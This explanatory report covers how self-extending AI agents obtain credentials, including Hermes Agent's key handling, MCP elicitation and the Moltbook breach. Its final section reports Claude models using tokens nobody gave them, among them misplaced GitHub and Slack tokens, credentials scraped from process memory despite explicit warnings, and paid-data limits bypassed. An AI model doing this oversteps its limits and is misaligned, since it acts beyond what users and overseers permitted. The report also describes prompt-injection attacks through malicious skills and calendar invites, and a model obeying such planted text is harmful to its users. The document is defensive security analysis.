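Several studies from 2026 tested newer models on skills. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has 87 tasks from fields such as science, finance and software. Skills written by people raised the average pass rate from 33.9 to 50.5 percent across 18 combinations of agent and model. In three of these combinations, the model also wrote its own skills before attempting each task. The table shows the change in pass rate, in percentage points, compared with having no skills.

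| Coding agent and model | Skills the model wrote | Skills people wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 | −8.1 | +18.2 |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | −11.3 | +19.7 |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | −11.5 | +24.8 |

Li and colleagues found in the records that the agent sometimes didn't open the skills it had written. In other cases, writing them took effort away from the task, or the skill contained errors stated confidently. *FinSkillBench* (2026), which covers investment work, found that, except with one weak model, agents loaded their own skills in nearly every attempt but still rarely became more accurate. So getting agents to open their skills wouldn't be enough to improve their accuracy.

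The self-written skills seem to have lacked testing. *Skill∞* (Tao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested the newer model GPT-6 Luna on 83 of the *SkillsBench* tasks. The model passed 45.5 percent of the time with no skill, 42.9 percent with a skill it had written just before the task, and 56.4 percent with skills written by people. In the paper's own method, an agent tries a draft skill, reads the record of what went wrong, then writes and tests revised versions. A separate reviewer, which can't see the reasoning behind the revisions, rejects any version that makes no real change or that the agent never opens. After at most four revised versions, the pass rate reached 60.7 percent.

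Part of that gain came from letting the agent improve its own instructions for revising skills. Without this step, the result was 55.9 percent, about level with the human-written skills. Scores rose from 36 to 92 percent in mathematics, although on only five tasks, but fell from 28.9 to 26.7 percent in finance, where human-written skills did better. Each skill used about 8.7 million tokens of input, which makes sense only for work that comes up often. The method also needs an automatic way to tell success from failure, such as a benchmark, which a user with an unusual invoice generally doesn't have.

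### Deciding when a tool is worth writing

Writing a good tool can be a waste of effort if nobody needs it again. Wang and Xu tested whether models take this into account. An agent receives 60 mathematics problems one at a time, drawn from eight types, and may write only three tools. Three of the types are expected to make up 85 percent of the problems. The sensible policy is to wait until a type appears a second time before writing a tool for it.

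The models did this well in a version of the test with colored balls, where they only had to choose which colors to keep. Claude Opus 4.8 committed to a color the first time it appeared 4 percent of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol 24 percent. When the same choice involved writing a working script, those figures rose to 99 and 100 percent, and both models spent nearly all their budget on whichever types came first. In the ball game, Opus reasoned about how often a color had appeared, but with scripts its reasoning was almost entirely about the problem at hand.

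Models can also miss a tool worth building. Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues made a game of locked doors in which an agent can search for keys one by one or combine two parts into a machine that produces keys. Claude Opus 4.8 built the machine less often than the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Larger models were generally better at finding the parts but less likely to combine them once they had both. They also tended to open all the doors more often, so skipping the machine wasn't always a mistake.

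Real agents are rarely limited to three tools, and writing too many eventually clutters the library. In *Self-Evolving Agents via Likelihood-Guided Tool-Space Optimization*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) gave the small model Qwen3.5-9B a growing library while keeping the tasks the same. With 240 tools available at once, its accuracy fell to 34.5 percent. When they gave it only a short list chosen for each kind of task, accuracy stayed at 53.8 percent or above. The software chooses the list by removing one tool's output from the record of an earlier task and measuring how much less probable the model's answer becomes. It drops tools that the answer hardly depends on. People had supplied the tools in this study, and the models were small, so the effect may be weaker for the strongest models. UCT reduces clutter between tasks by merging duplicate tools and discarding those that often fail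 or that the agent rarely uses.

### Correct tools can still be insecure

None of these scores measures security. A currency converter could return the right number of yen, write the user's API key to a log that other programs can read, and still pass a test that checks only the amount. Nguyen and colleagues advise against using DynaSaur in real deployments as it stands, because it runs whatever Python the model writes. Tao and colleagues recommend that people review what a finished skill does before deploying it, since an agent may load it without asking the user.

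Selecting tools for usefulness can make this worse. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that a dangerous tool stays in a library permanently once it proves useful. This is too strong as a general rule, since some systems do remove tools. But UCT's clean-up targets tools that fail or go unused, so it would miss a converter in regular use that leaks a key while giving correct totals.

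## How does a self-written tool get the credentials it needs?

A currency converter can neither fetch a rate nor leak a key until it has one. A key can reach a tool that an agent has just written by five approved routes:

| Route | Who holds the secret | Does the model see it? | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user pastes the key into the chat | The user, and whoever stores the conversation | Yes | Until someone cancels the key |
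| The template has a field for keys, and the software asks the user | A file or database on the machine that runs the agent | Not when the user enters it, but later if code prints it | Until someone deletes or cancels the key |
| The key is already in the agent's environment | The account that the agent runs under | Only if code prints it | As long as the key stays valid and in place |
| The user approves access through OAuth | Usually a token file on the agent's machine | Only if code prints it | Often a short time, though many programs can renew the token |
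| A service issues a key to the agent directly | The agent and the service | Often, because the key can arrive as the reply to the agent's own request | As long as the service decides |

The table leaves out credentials that agents find and use without anyone's approval.

### Pasting the key into the chat

Strands and Pi have no template field for keys, so a user of either may well paste one into the chat. The agent reports that the exchange-rate service requires a key, the user supplies it, and the model copies it into a command or a settings file. Pasting a key takes no preparation and works with almost any service.

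It also puts the key into the context window and into every stored copy of the conversation. In *How Smart Tasks handle external access*, CustomGPT.ai, which hosts agents for businesses, advises users to treat any key shared in a chat as potentially exposed. It recommends using one-time or short-lived keys with only the permissions the task needs, and revoking them afterwards. The company's agents don't ask before they run code or contact a service, so if the key allows deletion, there may be nothing else to stop an agent from deleting data because it misunderstood a request.

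A key pasted into a conversation can be exposed through the saved history. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Hermes-Agent package* describes a flaw of this kind in Hermes Agent, an open-source personal agent from Nous Research. Before version 0.16.0, Hermes saved conversation history in a file that any other account on the same computer could read. A pasted key would have stayed in that file until someone cleared the history.

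### Hermes Agent: the software asks for the key

BabyAGI's template lists the keys that a function needs, but the model could also get their values, because BabyAGI has built-in functions for adding and retrieving keys. Unless the developers made an exception for key retrieval, the log of function calls holds a copy of each key that the retrieval function returned.

Hermes Agent uses its template to ask for missing keys. People run Hermes on their own computer or server and talk to it in a terminal or through messaging apps such as Telegram. It gains most of its new abilities as skills. Nous Research's *Creating Skills* describes a field named `required_environment_variables`, which belongs in the settings at the top of a skill file. For a skill that converts invoices, those settings might look like this:

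```yaml
---
name: convert-invoice
description: Convert an invoice total to another currency.
required_environment_variables:
  - name: RATES_API_KEY
    prompt: "Exchange-rate API key"
    help: "Create a key on your account page at the rate provider"
    required_for: "today's exchange rates"
---
```

Only `name` is compulsory. It is the environment variable that the skill's code will read. The other entries hold text for the user: what to enter, where to get it and which feature needs it. When the agent loads the skill, Hermes goes through these steps:

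1. It checks whether RATES_API_KEY already has a value. The agent can find and load the skill even if the key is missing.
2. If the key is missing and the user is at the local terminal, Hermes opens a box and asks for it. A developer's note kept with Nous Research's *Creating Skills* compares the box to the one for an administrator's password: it hides what the user types and closes after 120 seconds. The user can also skip the question and carry on without the key.
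3. Hermes writes the value to a file named .env in its own folder, with permissions that keep other ordinary accounts on the machine from reading it. The value doesn't enter the context window.
4. It lets the variable through to the sandboxes where the skill's code runs, including containers on the same machine and sandboxes in the cloud.

Hermes doesn't collect keys over messaging apps. According to Nous Research's *Skills System*, it tells the user to run the setup command or edit the .env file on the machine itself. This keeps the key out of the chat history, but a user who forwards an invoice from a phone may have to wait until they are back at a computer to add the key.

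The last step matters because Hermes normally keeps secrets away from code that the model writes. Nous Research's *Security* lists a different filter for each place where code can run. The execute_code tool, which runs Python scripts, removes any variable with a word such as KEY, TOKEN or PASSWORD in its name. A Docker container, a common kind of sandbox, receives none of the host computer's variables by default. The local terminal removes only a fixed list of Hermes's own secrets. When a skill declares RATES_API_KEY, the variable passes through all three filters.

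In the source code, Nous Research grants this permission for the whole session, not just for the skill's own script. Once the invoice skill has loaded, any other script the agent runs in that session can also read the exchange-rate key.

Hermes asks the user only for missing values. Suppose the user has already stored a key for the note-taking service Notion for a different skill. If the invoice skill also declares NOTION_API_KEY, Hermes passes the stored value along as soon as the skill loads, without asking the user.

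According to comments in the source code, a malicious skill could once steal the keys that Hermes uses to pay for its language model, such as OPENAI_API_KEY, by declaring them and receiving them in execute_code. The developers responded with a list of protected names that no skill can declare. An earlier version of this check, published by Nous Research, allowed every name if the list failed to load, but the current version refuses them all. Any skill can still get keys for outside services by declaring them, because skills that connect to those services need them.

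INCIBE's *CVE-2026-9368* (2026), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists a medium-severity flaw in how execute_code handled environment variables in versions up to 2026.4.16. The notice doesn't give enough detail to tell whether this was the same flaw. Attack code was already public, and Nous Research hadn't replied to the person who reported the flaw.

### Who writes the question?

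Whoever writes a skill also writes the question that the user sees. For skills that ship with Hermes, the writer is a developer whose work other people have reviewed. But Hermes can also write skills itself, by supplying the complete text of the skill file, including its settings.

The documented rules don't prevent the agent from using the credential field. Nous Research's *Hermes Agent Skill Authoring* lists the software's checks: the file must have the right layout, a name, a description and some body text. The guide, which is itself a skill that Hermes can load, also recommends a section on the variables a skill needs and where to get the keys. So an agent that writes the invoice skill can very probably make Hermes open the masked box and can choose the words that go with it.

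The box doesn't send the key to the skill's author, so this is less dangerous than a fake login page. The instructions around the box are more likely to cause trouble. The model could misremember where to get a key, or ask for one that can change an account when a read-only key would do. It could also copy the wording from somewhere else. For example, Hermes's /learn command turns a web page into a skill, and a prompt injection in that page could make the help text direct the user to an imitation of the provider's website.

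By default, Hermes saves the skills it writes without asking for approval. Users can turn on a setting that holds each change until they have reviewed it. They can also turn on a scanner for agent-written skills, which Nous Research leaves off by default because the agent could run the same code through the terminal anyway. That argument is fair for code but weaker for key requests, because the skill displays text written by the model next to a password box that users have good reason to trust.

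A skill can also bypass the field. Snyk's *hermes-atropos-environments* (2026), an automated audit by a security company, gave one Hermes skill a high risk rating because it instructs the agent to ask users for API keys and reuse them in every command for the session. The keys then pass through the chat instead of the masked box.

### What "never shown to the model" covers

Nous Research describes these secrets as "never shown to the model." That is accurate when the user types the key. Afterwards it depends on the code, because a script that can read the key from a variable can also print it, and the model reads what the script prints.

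A key can reach the model by accident. Some services take the key as part of the web address. If such a request fails, the widely used Python library `requests` can include the full address in its error message, and a tool that returns the message to the model also returns the key. A model debugging a tool that can't read its key might also print every environment variable.

As a second defense in these cases, Hermes removes text that looks like a key, token or password from tool output before the model or the logs receive it, according to Nous Research's *Running Hermes on a Personal or Work Machine*. This should catch many accidental leaks, but because the filter works by recognizing patterns, it would probably miss a key printed backwards or with a space after each letter. A script could also send the key straight to another computer, leaving no output to filter.

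Nous Research's *Hermes Agent Security Policy* describes filtering variables as a way to reduce casual theft and adds, "It is not containment." In the company's view, only the operating system can contain a model that is working against its user, for example by running the whole agent inside a sandbox.

Hermes also blocks its file-reading tool from opening .env files, but the terminal runs under the same account and can print them with a simple command. Hermes's session database stores each command as the agent ran it. If the model puts a key in a command, the key stays in the database, even though Hermes hides it when displaying old commands for approval.

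### Keys that are already there

A tool often needs no new key because the agent's environment already holds one. If a developer set RATES_API_KEY last year for another program, the converter may work on the first try, without the agent asking anyone for permission to use the key.

This works because of ambient authority: a program inherits every permission of the account it runs under, whether or not its task needs them. When a developer starts an agent on a laptop without a sandbox, the agent runs under the developer's account, and so does every tool it writes. The converter needs one key for one website. On a typical developer's laptop, it could also reach most of the following:

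| Place | What it usually holds |
|---|---|
| ~/.aws | Keys to an Amazon cloud account |
| ~/.ssh | Private keys for logging in to servers and code repositories |
| ~/.kube | Access to clusters of servers |
| ~/.netrc | Saved usernames and passwords for command-line programs |
| .env files in project folders | Keys for the software the developer is working on |
| ~/.codex/auth.json and ~/.claude/.credentials.json | Logins for the coding agents Codex and Claude Code |
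| ~/.hermes/.env | The keys that the user gave Hermes for other skills |

Hermes prevents its file-editing tools from changing several of these places. A shell command can still read or overwrite them, because the operating system gives any program run from the developer's account, including a currency converter the agent wrote, the same permissions as the developer. Nous Research's security policy calls everything within reach the "trust envelope" and defines it as whatever the user has implicitly granted by running Hermes. A user who only wanted an invoice converted may not realize how much access they have granted.

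Developers have a practical reason to leave this access in place. A test in the Hermes source code checks that the terminal keeps the user's ordinary access to Amazon's cloud, and Nous Research explains in a comment that removing it would break the work of everyone who uses the agent to manage cloud systems. Those users want the agent to have the same access they have. In *Agents run amok*, Kirk (2026) quotes the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly, who goes further and argues that a personal agent is valuable because it breaks the principle of least privilege.

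That is true of an agent as a whole, but each tool doesn't necessarily need everything the agent has. An assistant might need a calendar, a mailbox and a cloud account during a week, while the converter needs none of them. Ambient authority gives the converter access to all three because it applies to the whole account.

It also means one mistake can expose a lot. O'Reilly found many OpenClaw control panels open to the internet because their owners had misconfigured the servers in front of them. The panels contained API keys, OAuth tokens and complete conversation histories.

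A sandbox can limit the access a tool inherits if someone turns it on and it covers the code that runs the tool. UiPath, an automation software company, has a sandbox that can be switched off, in which case shell commands run with the user's full rights. Moving Hermes's terminal into a container confines shell commands, but according to Nous Research's policy, execute_code still runs on the host computer, so a converter that the agent runs through it would start outside the container. Strands Agents' *Strands Shell Security Model* describes a stricter arrangement, in which commands can open only the folders a developer has listed and the shell adds keys to requests for particular web addresses.

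Another remedy is to give the agent its own identity. OpenAI advises companies to distinguish an agent from the person responsible for it and to limit what the agent can reach. On the laptop, this could be as simple as a separate user account with no Amazon keys in its home folder. The converter would still inherit everything in that account, which would hold much less than the user's own.

### Approving access through OAuth

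Hermes keeps an OAuth token in a file, and a skill that needs the token lists that file in its `required_credential_files` field. The skill for Google's office apps, for example, needs one file with the user's token and another that identifies the program to Google.

When the skill loads, Hermes checks whether the files exist. If one is missing, it marks the skill as needing setup. Otherwise, it makes the files available read-only inside a Docker container. With Modal, a cloud sandbox service, it copies them again before each command, so the user can sign in halfway through a session and let the agent continue.

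Read-only access stops the skill's code from changing the token, but not from reading it or sending it elsewhere. If the token is stolen, its limited permissions and expiry date reduce the harm. The expiry date helps less if the file also holds a refresh token, which a program exchanges for a new access token when the old one expires.

OAuth suits self-written tools less well than API keys in one respect, because someone usually has to register a program with the service before it can send users to the login page. This is why the Google skill needs its second file. An agent can write a calendar tool in a minute, but the tool can't ask for access until someone has registered it. Many small services, probably including the exchange-rate service, offer only API keys.

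A token can also end up in a program that the user never approved on the login page. If Hermes has no working login for OpenAI's or Anthropic's models, it can by default use the ones that Codex and Claude Code have saved on the same computer. It has access to them because it runs under the same user account. The saved refresh tokens work only once, so if Hermes renews a login first, it invalidates the other program's copy. The user may then find that Claude Code has stopped working for no obvious reason. Nous Research documents this behavior and provides a setting to turn it off.

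### Keys issued to the agent: Moltbook

On the remaining route, the service gives a key directly to the agent, so no person has to create one on an account page. This is very convenient for a self-extending agent, which could find an exchange-rate service, register, receive a key and finish the invoice while the user is at lunch.

Moltbook, which launched in late January 2026 as a social network for OpenClaw AI agents, worked much like this. A user registered an agent by downloading a few instruction files and a small package, and Moltbook then generated an API key that let the agent post. By early February, the site counted more than 1.6 million agents, some of them simple spam bots, according to Kirk, who works on threat intelligence at the identity company Okta.

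Moltbook had also put a key to its own database in the code it sends to every visitor's browser. Anyone who inspected the page could find the key and use it to open the production database without logging in. The database included the API keys of registered agents, which a stranger could use to post as somebody else's agent. Kirk gives the example of a popular agent suddenly promoting a cryptocurrency fraud. The database also exposed private messages and the names and email addresses of the agents' owners. Moltbook fixed the problem after at least two parties reported it.

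The error was a basic one that could have happened to any website, and Kirk treats it as a side issue next to the access that people give their agents. Moltbook's developer said that AI had built the site and that he hadn't written a line of its code, which may help explain why nobody noticed. The case still shows that this route depends on the service's security. A user can store a key carefully on their own machine, but the service has a copy or some way to check it, and the user can't inspect how the service protects its side. Here a single exposed key opened the accounts of every agent in the database.

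An agent's Moltbook key let its holder post on Moltbook. The damage would have been worse with a key from a payment company or an email provider, which could have let its holder move money or reset passwords.

Kirk recommends that agents use short-lived tokens with narrow permissions, which an intermediary issues on behalf of a real user and records for later checks. Expiring tokens would have made a copy of Moltbook's database useless sooner, although anyone with access to the live database could have kept taking new ones. Nous Research already does part of this for its own model service. A setting in its *Environment Variables Reference* makes Hermes replace its agent key when the key has less than 30 minutes left. This works because Nous Research controls both the service and the agent. A small exchange-rate provider is more likely to issue one long-lived key and leave the recipient to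 protect it.

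## What happens when a model asks a user for a key?

An agent that has just written a currency converter might tell its user that it needs an API key for the exchange-rate service, and that they can paste it into the chat. The user assigned the job a minute ago and probably won't find the request odd. But the same message can appear for three different reasons.

### Three requests that look alike

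| Request | Why the agent asks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Needed | The tool can't work without the key | The exchange-rate service rejects requests that have no key, and the user hasn't stored one |
| Mistaken or too broad | The model has misjudged what the tool needs | The agent asks for a key that can change the account, though a read-only key would do |
| Planted | An attacker's text has led the model to ask | A web page about exchange rates hides an instruction to collect the key and send it elsewhere |

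A misleading error message can lead an agent to ask for a key that the user has already supplied. Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, describe how a key store made by their company, Corvic AI, put a key in the wrong part of a request to an economic-data service. The service replied that no key was set. An agent that read this reply could reasonably ask the user for the key again.

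A planted request comes from a prompt injection or a malicious skill. The user can't identify one from the chat, which shows the model's message but not the text that led to it. That text may be in a skill file, web page or tool output that the user never opened. The same model writes all three kinds of request in the same tone. A planted request can even be entirely accurate, naming a real service and purpose, because the attacker only needs to change where the key goes afterwards.

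Asking the agent whether it needs the key is a weak test, because any instruction an attacker has planted is still in the context window when the model answers. The provider's documentation is a better check, since it should state whether the service requires a key and what permissions a key can have. Checking it exposes many mistaken requests, but not a planted request for a key that the task does need.

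### Planted requests in practice

In February 2026, the security company Trend Micro described 39 malicious skills for OpenClaw whose instructions falsely listed a program as something the user had to install first. The program was malware for Macs. Depending on the model, the agent either installed it or urged the user to install it. Once running, the malware opened a fake dialogue box that asked for the user's password. It then collected documents and the passwords, certificates and private keys stored in the Mac's keychain.

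The password box came from the malware, not the chat, but by then the user had already seen the program as a routine setup step in a task they had given the agent. In Trend Micro's tests, Claude Opus 4.5 recognized the trick and stopped. The older GPT-4o either installed the program silently or kept prompting the user to install it. Both models are now out of date, and Trend Micro doesn't report how many people entered a password.

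An attacker may not need a skill. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025) describes an attack on Google's assistant that used only a calendar invitation. The researchers put an instruction in a meeting's title, and the model read it when the user asked about upcoming meetings. After the user thanked the assistant, it recommended an investment and gave a link the researchers had chosen. The link led to a fundraising page, but an attacker could link to a fake login page instead. The researchers argue that such a link is more dangerous than one in an email or text message because people trust the assistant.

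### Would users notice?

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, tested how far this trust goes. Each of their 303 participants did three tasks, such as choosing a job candidate or answering email, with an agent that the researchers had compromised. Afterwards, the researchers asked whether anything had seemed unusual and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing. Participants saw one of three kinds of warning:

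| Warning | Participants who noticed something |
|---|---|
| One notice at the start | 8.6% |
| A small reminder beside every reply | 20.0% |
| An alert that interrupted the work when the agent's output was suspicious | 25.0% |

Only 2.7 percent of participants correctly identified the attack. Li and colleagues attribute this to people focusing on whether a delegated task is done, rather than on whether something is safe, as they would with a strange email. Technical expertise did not help. When the agent recommended a malicious Python package in one task, none of the technical professionals noticed, compared with 8.1 percent of other participants.

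The benefit of stronger warnings is uncertain. The paper reports groups of about 100 people each in one place and groups of 183, 60 and 60 in another. If the second set is right, the difference between the reminder and the interrupting alert is three people. The tasks also didn't include a direct request for a key, so the study shows how rarely people notice a compromised agent but doesn't show how often they would give it a credential.

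Chatbots can certainly get people to disclose other kinds of information. In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 502 people to talk to different chatbots, some of which were instructed to draw out personal details. More than 90 percent of the people who talked to the instructed chatbots disclosed something, compared with 24 percent of those invited to volunteer details on a form before a chat. One of the instructed chatbots offered sympathy and relatable stories. It collected less than the blunter ones, but participants trusted it as much as an ordinary chatbot and were no more likely to report giving it false information.

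The 90 percent figure can't be applied to keys, because the most common disclosures were age, hobbies and country, and people presumably guard passwords more closely. But participants disliked questions that seemed irrelevant to what they had asked for, and a request for an exchange-rate key during a currency conversion is clearly relevant.

### Where a pasted key goes

Kenney and colleagues divide the exposure of a credential into five stages. If the user pastes the exchange-rate key into the chat, those stages might look like this:

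| Stage | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | A reusable secret enters a message, file or tool setting | The user pastes the key into the chat |
| Propagation | Software copies the secret to other places | The model puts the key in a command, and the agent's software logs the command |
| Trigger | An injected instruction, a malicious tool or a model's mistake leads to disclosure or misuse | A week later, the agent reads a web page with a hidden instruction to send out any keys it can find |
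| Execution | Someone uses the permissions that the key carries | A stranger makes thousands of requests on the user's account |
| Persistence | The key keeps working outside the agent | The stranger still has access after the user shuts the agent down |

A pasted key may never get beyond propagation. But that stage alone can leave copies in several places:

- the conversation history, on the user's machine or with the company that hosts the agent
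- logs of the commands and tool calls that the agent made
- the agent's long-term memory, including any database it searches for notes from earlier conversations
- code and settings files that the model wrote
- error messages that repeat part of a failed request

Some software relies on users typing credentials into the chat. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) describes one such add-on for MCP servers, in which the model passes the credentials to the right server. A malicious server can then steal them from the conversation history.

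Deleting the message removes only one of these copies. The user may not know about the others, and some may be on somebody else's computers. Even a perfect clean-up wouldn't recover a copy that a stranger had already taken.

The user has to replace the key instead, by creating a new one on the provider's website, storing it somewhere other than the chat and canceling the old one. Every copy of the old key then stops working, including copies that nobody has found. If there are signs of misuse, the user should cancel the old key first, even though the converter will stop working for a few minutes. Replacing a key doesn't undo what someone has already done with it, so the user should also check the account for unfamiliar requests or charges.

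Kenney and colleagues point out that developers can prevent introduction and propagation entirely by keeping reusable keys away from the model and the code it runs. The execution stage would still be dangerous, because an agent that has never seen a key can use it through other software to delete something the key allows it to delete.

They also advise developers to detect and block keys in chat messages and to offer a connector, a stored connection to the service, instead. Lovable, a company whose agent builds apps from written descriptions, has the agent ask for keys through a secure input box, separate from ordinary messages. If a user pastes a key into the chat anyway and the agent recognizes the service, it offers to set up a connector with the key already filled in. This is convenient, but it keeps an exposed key in use. Asking for a new key would be safer, particularly since Lovable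 itself tells users never to paste keys into the chat.

### Asking outside the chat

MCP, the standard through which many agents get their tools, has rules for these requests. A server can ask the user for information through the AI application, a process that MCP calls elicitation. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026), part of the version dated July 28, 2026, defines two ways to do it:

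- **Form mode** shows a form inside the application. The user's answers pass through the application on their way to the server.
- **URL mode** sends the user to a web page outside the application. The application knows the page's address but not what the user types there.

A server must use URL mode, not a form, to request passwords, API keys, access tokens or payment credentials. It may still use a form to request a name, email address or username. The 2025 Model Context Protocol proposal that introduced URL mode gave the reason that credentials must never pass through intermediary systems. Each system that handles a key might keep a copy.

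Suppose the currency converter is a tool on an MCP server, and the user hasn't given that server a key. The exchange would go roughly like this:

1. The model calls the converter, and the application passes the call to the server.
2. The server replies that it needs something from the user. It sends a web address and a short explanation, such as a request to provide an API key to continue.
3. The application shows the user which server is asking and the full address of the page. The user can agree to open it, decline or dismiss the request.
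4. If the user agrees, the application opens the page in a browser window that neither it nor the model can read.
5. The server checks that the person on the page is the one who started the request. The user enters the key, and the server stores it with that user's account.
6. The application sends the original call again. The server uses the stored key to fetch the rate and returns the total in yen, without the key.

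In step 3, the user agrees only to open the page, so that agreement doesn't show whether they have entered a key. In the 2025 version, the server could send a notice when the user had finished. The developers removed that notice in 2026, according to Model Context Protocol (2026), and the application now repeats the call to check. If the user hasn't finished, the server can wait or repeat its request.

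The Agent Client Protocol, which connects agents to the applications people use them in, has a similar rule adapted from MCP. The rule applies to the agent itself, which must use a web page for credentials and must not put them in the model's context. If the application can't open such pages, the agent must find another safe method or let the operation fail rather than fall back on a form.

MCP's rules lead to the same result, since a server can't use a mode that the application doesn't support. The user of an older application may then have to put the key in a settings file by hand. That keeps the key out of the chat, but Trail of Bits found that every account on the computer could read the Claude desktop application's settings file, which can contain keys.

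MCP's elicitation rules help less with tools that agents write for themselves. A Python file that follows the Strands template isn't an MCP server and has no web page where a user could enter a key. An agent could write a server and a page, but then the model would have written the page that collects the secret. The rules also cover only requests from servers, so they don't stop a model from asking for a key in an ordinary chat message.

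### When the web page is false

URL mode protects a key from the application and the model, but not from the owner of the page. A malicious server could send the user to an imitation of a real provider's website and keep whatever the user types. It could also ignore the rules and ask for a key in a form under a harmless-sounding label.

MCP requires applications to show the full address and get the user's consent before opening it. They must not load the page in advance. MCP also recommends, but does not require, that they highlight the domain (the part of the address that identifies the site) and warn about suspicious addresses, such as ones that may contain look-alike letters from another alphabet.

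All of this depends on the user recognizing the right domain, which can be hard. In MCP's example, the page for entering an API key belongs to the MCP server, not to the service that issued the key, so a user could see an unfamiliar domain even when nothing is wrong. OAuth is somewhat better because the user ends up on the service's own login page. But the link the user approves may first open a page on the MCP server, which then redirects the browser, so the user needs to check the address again before signing in.

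A genuine link can also be part of an attack. Model Context Protocol gives the example of Alice, an attacker who starts connecting an outside account to an honest server. The server gives Alice a link, and she tricks Bob, another user of the server, into opening it. Bob signs in and approves access, thinking that he is connecting his own account. If the server doesn't check who opened the link, it stores the token for Bob's account under Alice's name. Bob could inspect the address carefully and find nothing wrong, so the standard requires the server to check that the same person starts and finishes the process.

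Belt's *MCP Phantom Task Injection* showed that an attacker could make a legitimate server send its own user a request for credentials. Anthropic replied that a server following the standard would block the attack.

### What developers forbid

OpenAI sets stricter rules than MCP for plugins in the directory that ChatGPT and Codex share. Its *Plugin guidelines* forbid plugins from collecting, soliciting or processing API keys, passwords or one-time login codes. Plugins also must not request secrets in the descriptions that the model reads. If a plugin's server requires users to log in, the developer must tell them about every permission it requests and request only those it needs. Read literally, the ban would also cover API keys that users type into a web page, so OAuth is the obvious alternative.

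Anthropic's directory policy for Claude is similar. Remote MCP servers that require authentication must use OAuth, and software may collect only the data it needs to work. Skills and servers must not contain hidden instructions or direct Claude to fetch instructions from elsewhere about how to behave. The OpenClaw skills that Trend Micro found would probably have broken that last rule, since they sent the agent to an outside website for the installation steps.

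Anthropic also prohibits the model itself from entering sensitive data in Claude in Chrome, an extension that lets Claude operate a web browser. If a task requires a login, the password manager 1Password can fill it in after showing the user which saved login Claude has requested. The user can approve the request, choose another login or refuse. Claude stops reading the page while this happens and learns only which login 1Password used. Because 1Password, not the model, produces the approval screen, an attacker's text in the chat can't change where the password goes. A user could still approve a login that the task doesn't need.

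OpenAI's and Anthropic's directory rules apply to software that developers submit for listing, so they don't cover a currency converter that an agent writes in the middle of a task and doesn't submit. Unless the agent's own software controls how it asks for keys, the user has to decide whether to believe whatever request the model writes.

### What a legitimate request should contain

A good request gives the user enough information to check it or to limit the harm if it turns out to be false. For the invoice, it would include:

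| Part | Example | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| Service | The name of the exchange-rate provider | Open the provider's website independently, without using a link from the chat |
| Purpose | Fetching today's euro-to-yen rate for this invoice | Check that the task needs this service and that the service requires a key |
| Narrowest permission | Read-only access to exchange rates | Create a separate key with only that permission |
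| Expiry | The end of the day, for a single invoice | Set an expiry date or cancel the key afterwards |
| Place to enter it | A masked box in the agent's software, like the one in Hermes Agent, or a page on a domain the user recognizes | Refuse to paste the key into the chat |

An attacker can write a request that contains all five parts, so their presence doesn't prove that the request is legitimate. The permission and the expiry date are the most useful protections because the provider enforces them no matter who holds the key. For example, someone who steals a key that can only read exchange rates and expires at midnight can do little with it.

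If the provider offers only one kind of key, with full access and no expiry date, the agent should tell the user so before asking for it. The user can then look for another provider, or create a key for this invoice and cancel it when the total is ready.

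## Do agents use credentials that nobody gave them?

An agent that needs a key for its currency converter can ask the user or search the machine for one. Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed in 2026 that their models had found credentials and used them without permission. Outside the laboratories, a coding agent used a token from an unrelated file to delete a company's live database.

An agent usually runs with ambient authority, so it can reach many keys that its user never intended for the task. In the cases below, an agent took such a key.

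### Tokens that Claude found at Anthropic

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the safety report that accompanied the model in February 2026, describes two cases from staff use.

In one case, a user asked the model to open a pull request (a proposal to change shared code) on GitHub. The model had no login. Instead of asking the user to sign in, it searched an internal system, found a misplaced access token and used it. Anthropic says the model knew the token belonged to someone else.

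In the other case, the model needed to search the company's internal knowledge base but had no tool for it. It found a token for the chat service Slack on the computer where it was running, then used an ordinary command-line program to message a Slack bot that answers questions from the knowledge base. The message appeared in a public channel under the user's name. This case is less clear-cut than the GitHub one because staff had deliberately given the model broad permissions on that machine. It is also the closest to self-extension, because the model used a command and a token in place of the missing tool.

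Anthropic had asked staff to report anything surprising, and it also had an older model check about 10 percent of Opus 4.6's actions in internal coding work. That check turned up occasional further cases where Opus 4.6 was too aggressive in getting tokens. Because of the early reports, Anthropic wrote new tests for actions that users hadn't approved.

Early versions of the next major model, Claude Mythos Preview, searched the memory of other running programs for credentials, according to Anthropic's system card from April 2026. In several cases they obtained credentials that staff had deliberately withheld, for messaging services, code storage and Anthropic's own API. Some attempts came after the model had received an explicit warning from the agent's software not to work around the obstacle.

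A 24-hour safety check before the model's wider release to staff missed the worst of this behavior. Anthropic found it only by monitoring everyday use. It occurred in long working sessions on networked computers, which Anthropic's automated tests do not imitate well. Anthropic adjusted the training several times and considers the final version greatly improved, but not free of the problem.

### Tokens on the open internet

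Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, covers four kinds of behavior. One is working around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* gives details of two such cases, both involving Claude Mythos 5:

| | Property map | State agency dashboard |
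|---|---|---|
| Setting | An evaluation | A company researcher's own work |
| Obstacle | The public data was available only for a fee | The same |
| Credential | Working access tokens in a settings file that the map sends to browsers | A token that the dashboard gives to any visitor |
| Result | The model queried the map's server directly | The model queried the database without paying |

The websites sent these tokens to every visitor, so they were hardly secret. But a token for viewing a map doesn't authorize anyone to get the underlying data without paying the fee, and the model used the tokens without requesting permission.

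According to a White House statement quoted in Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*, Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September. The company notified the agencies involved and described the real-world impact as minimal. US officials said they now required AI companies to notify affected parties.

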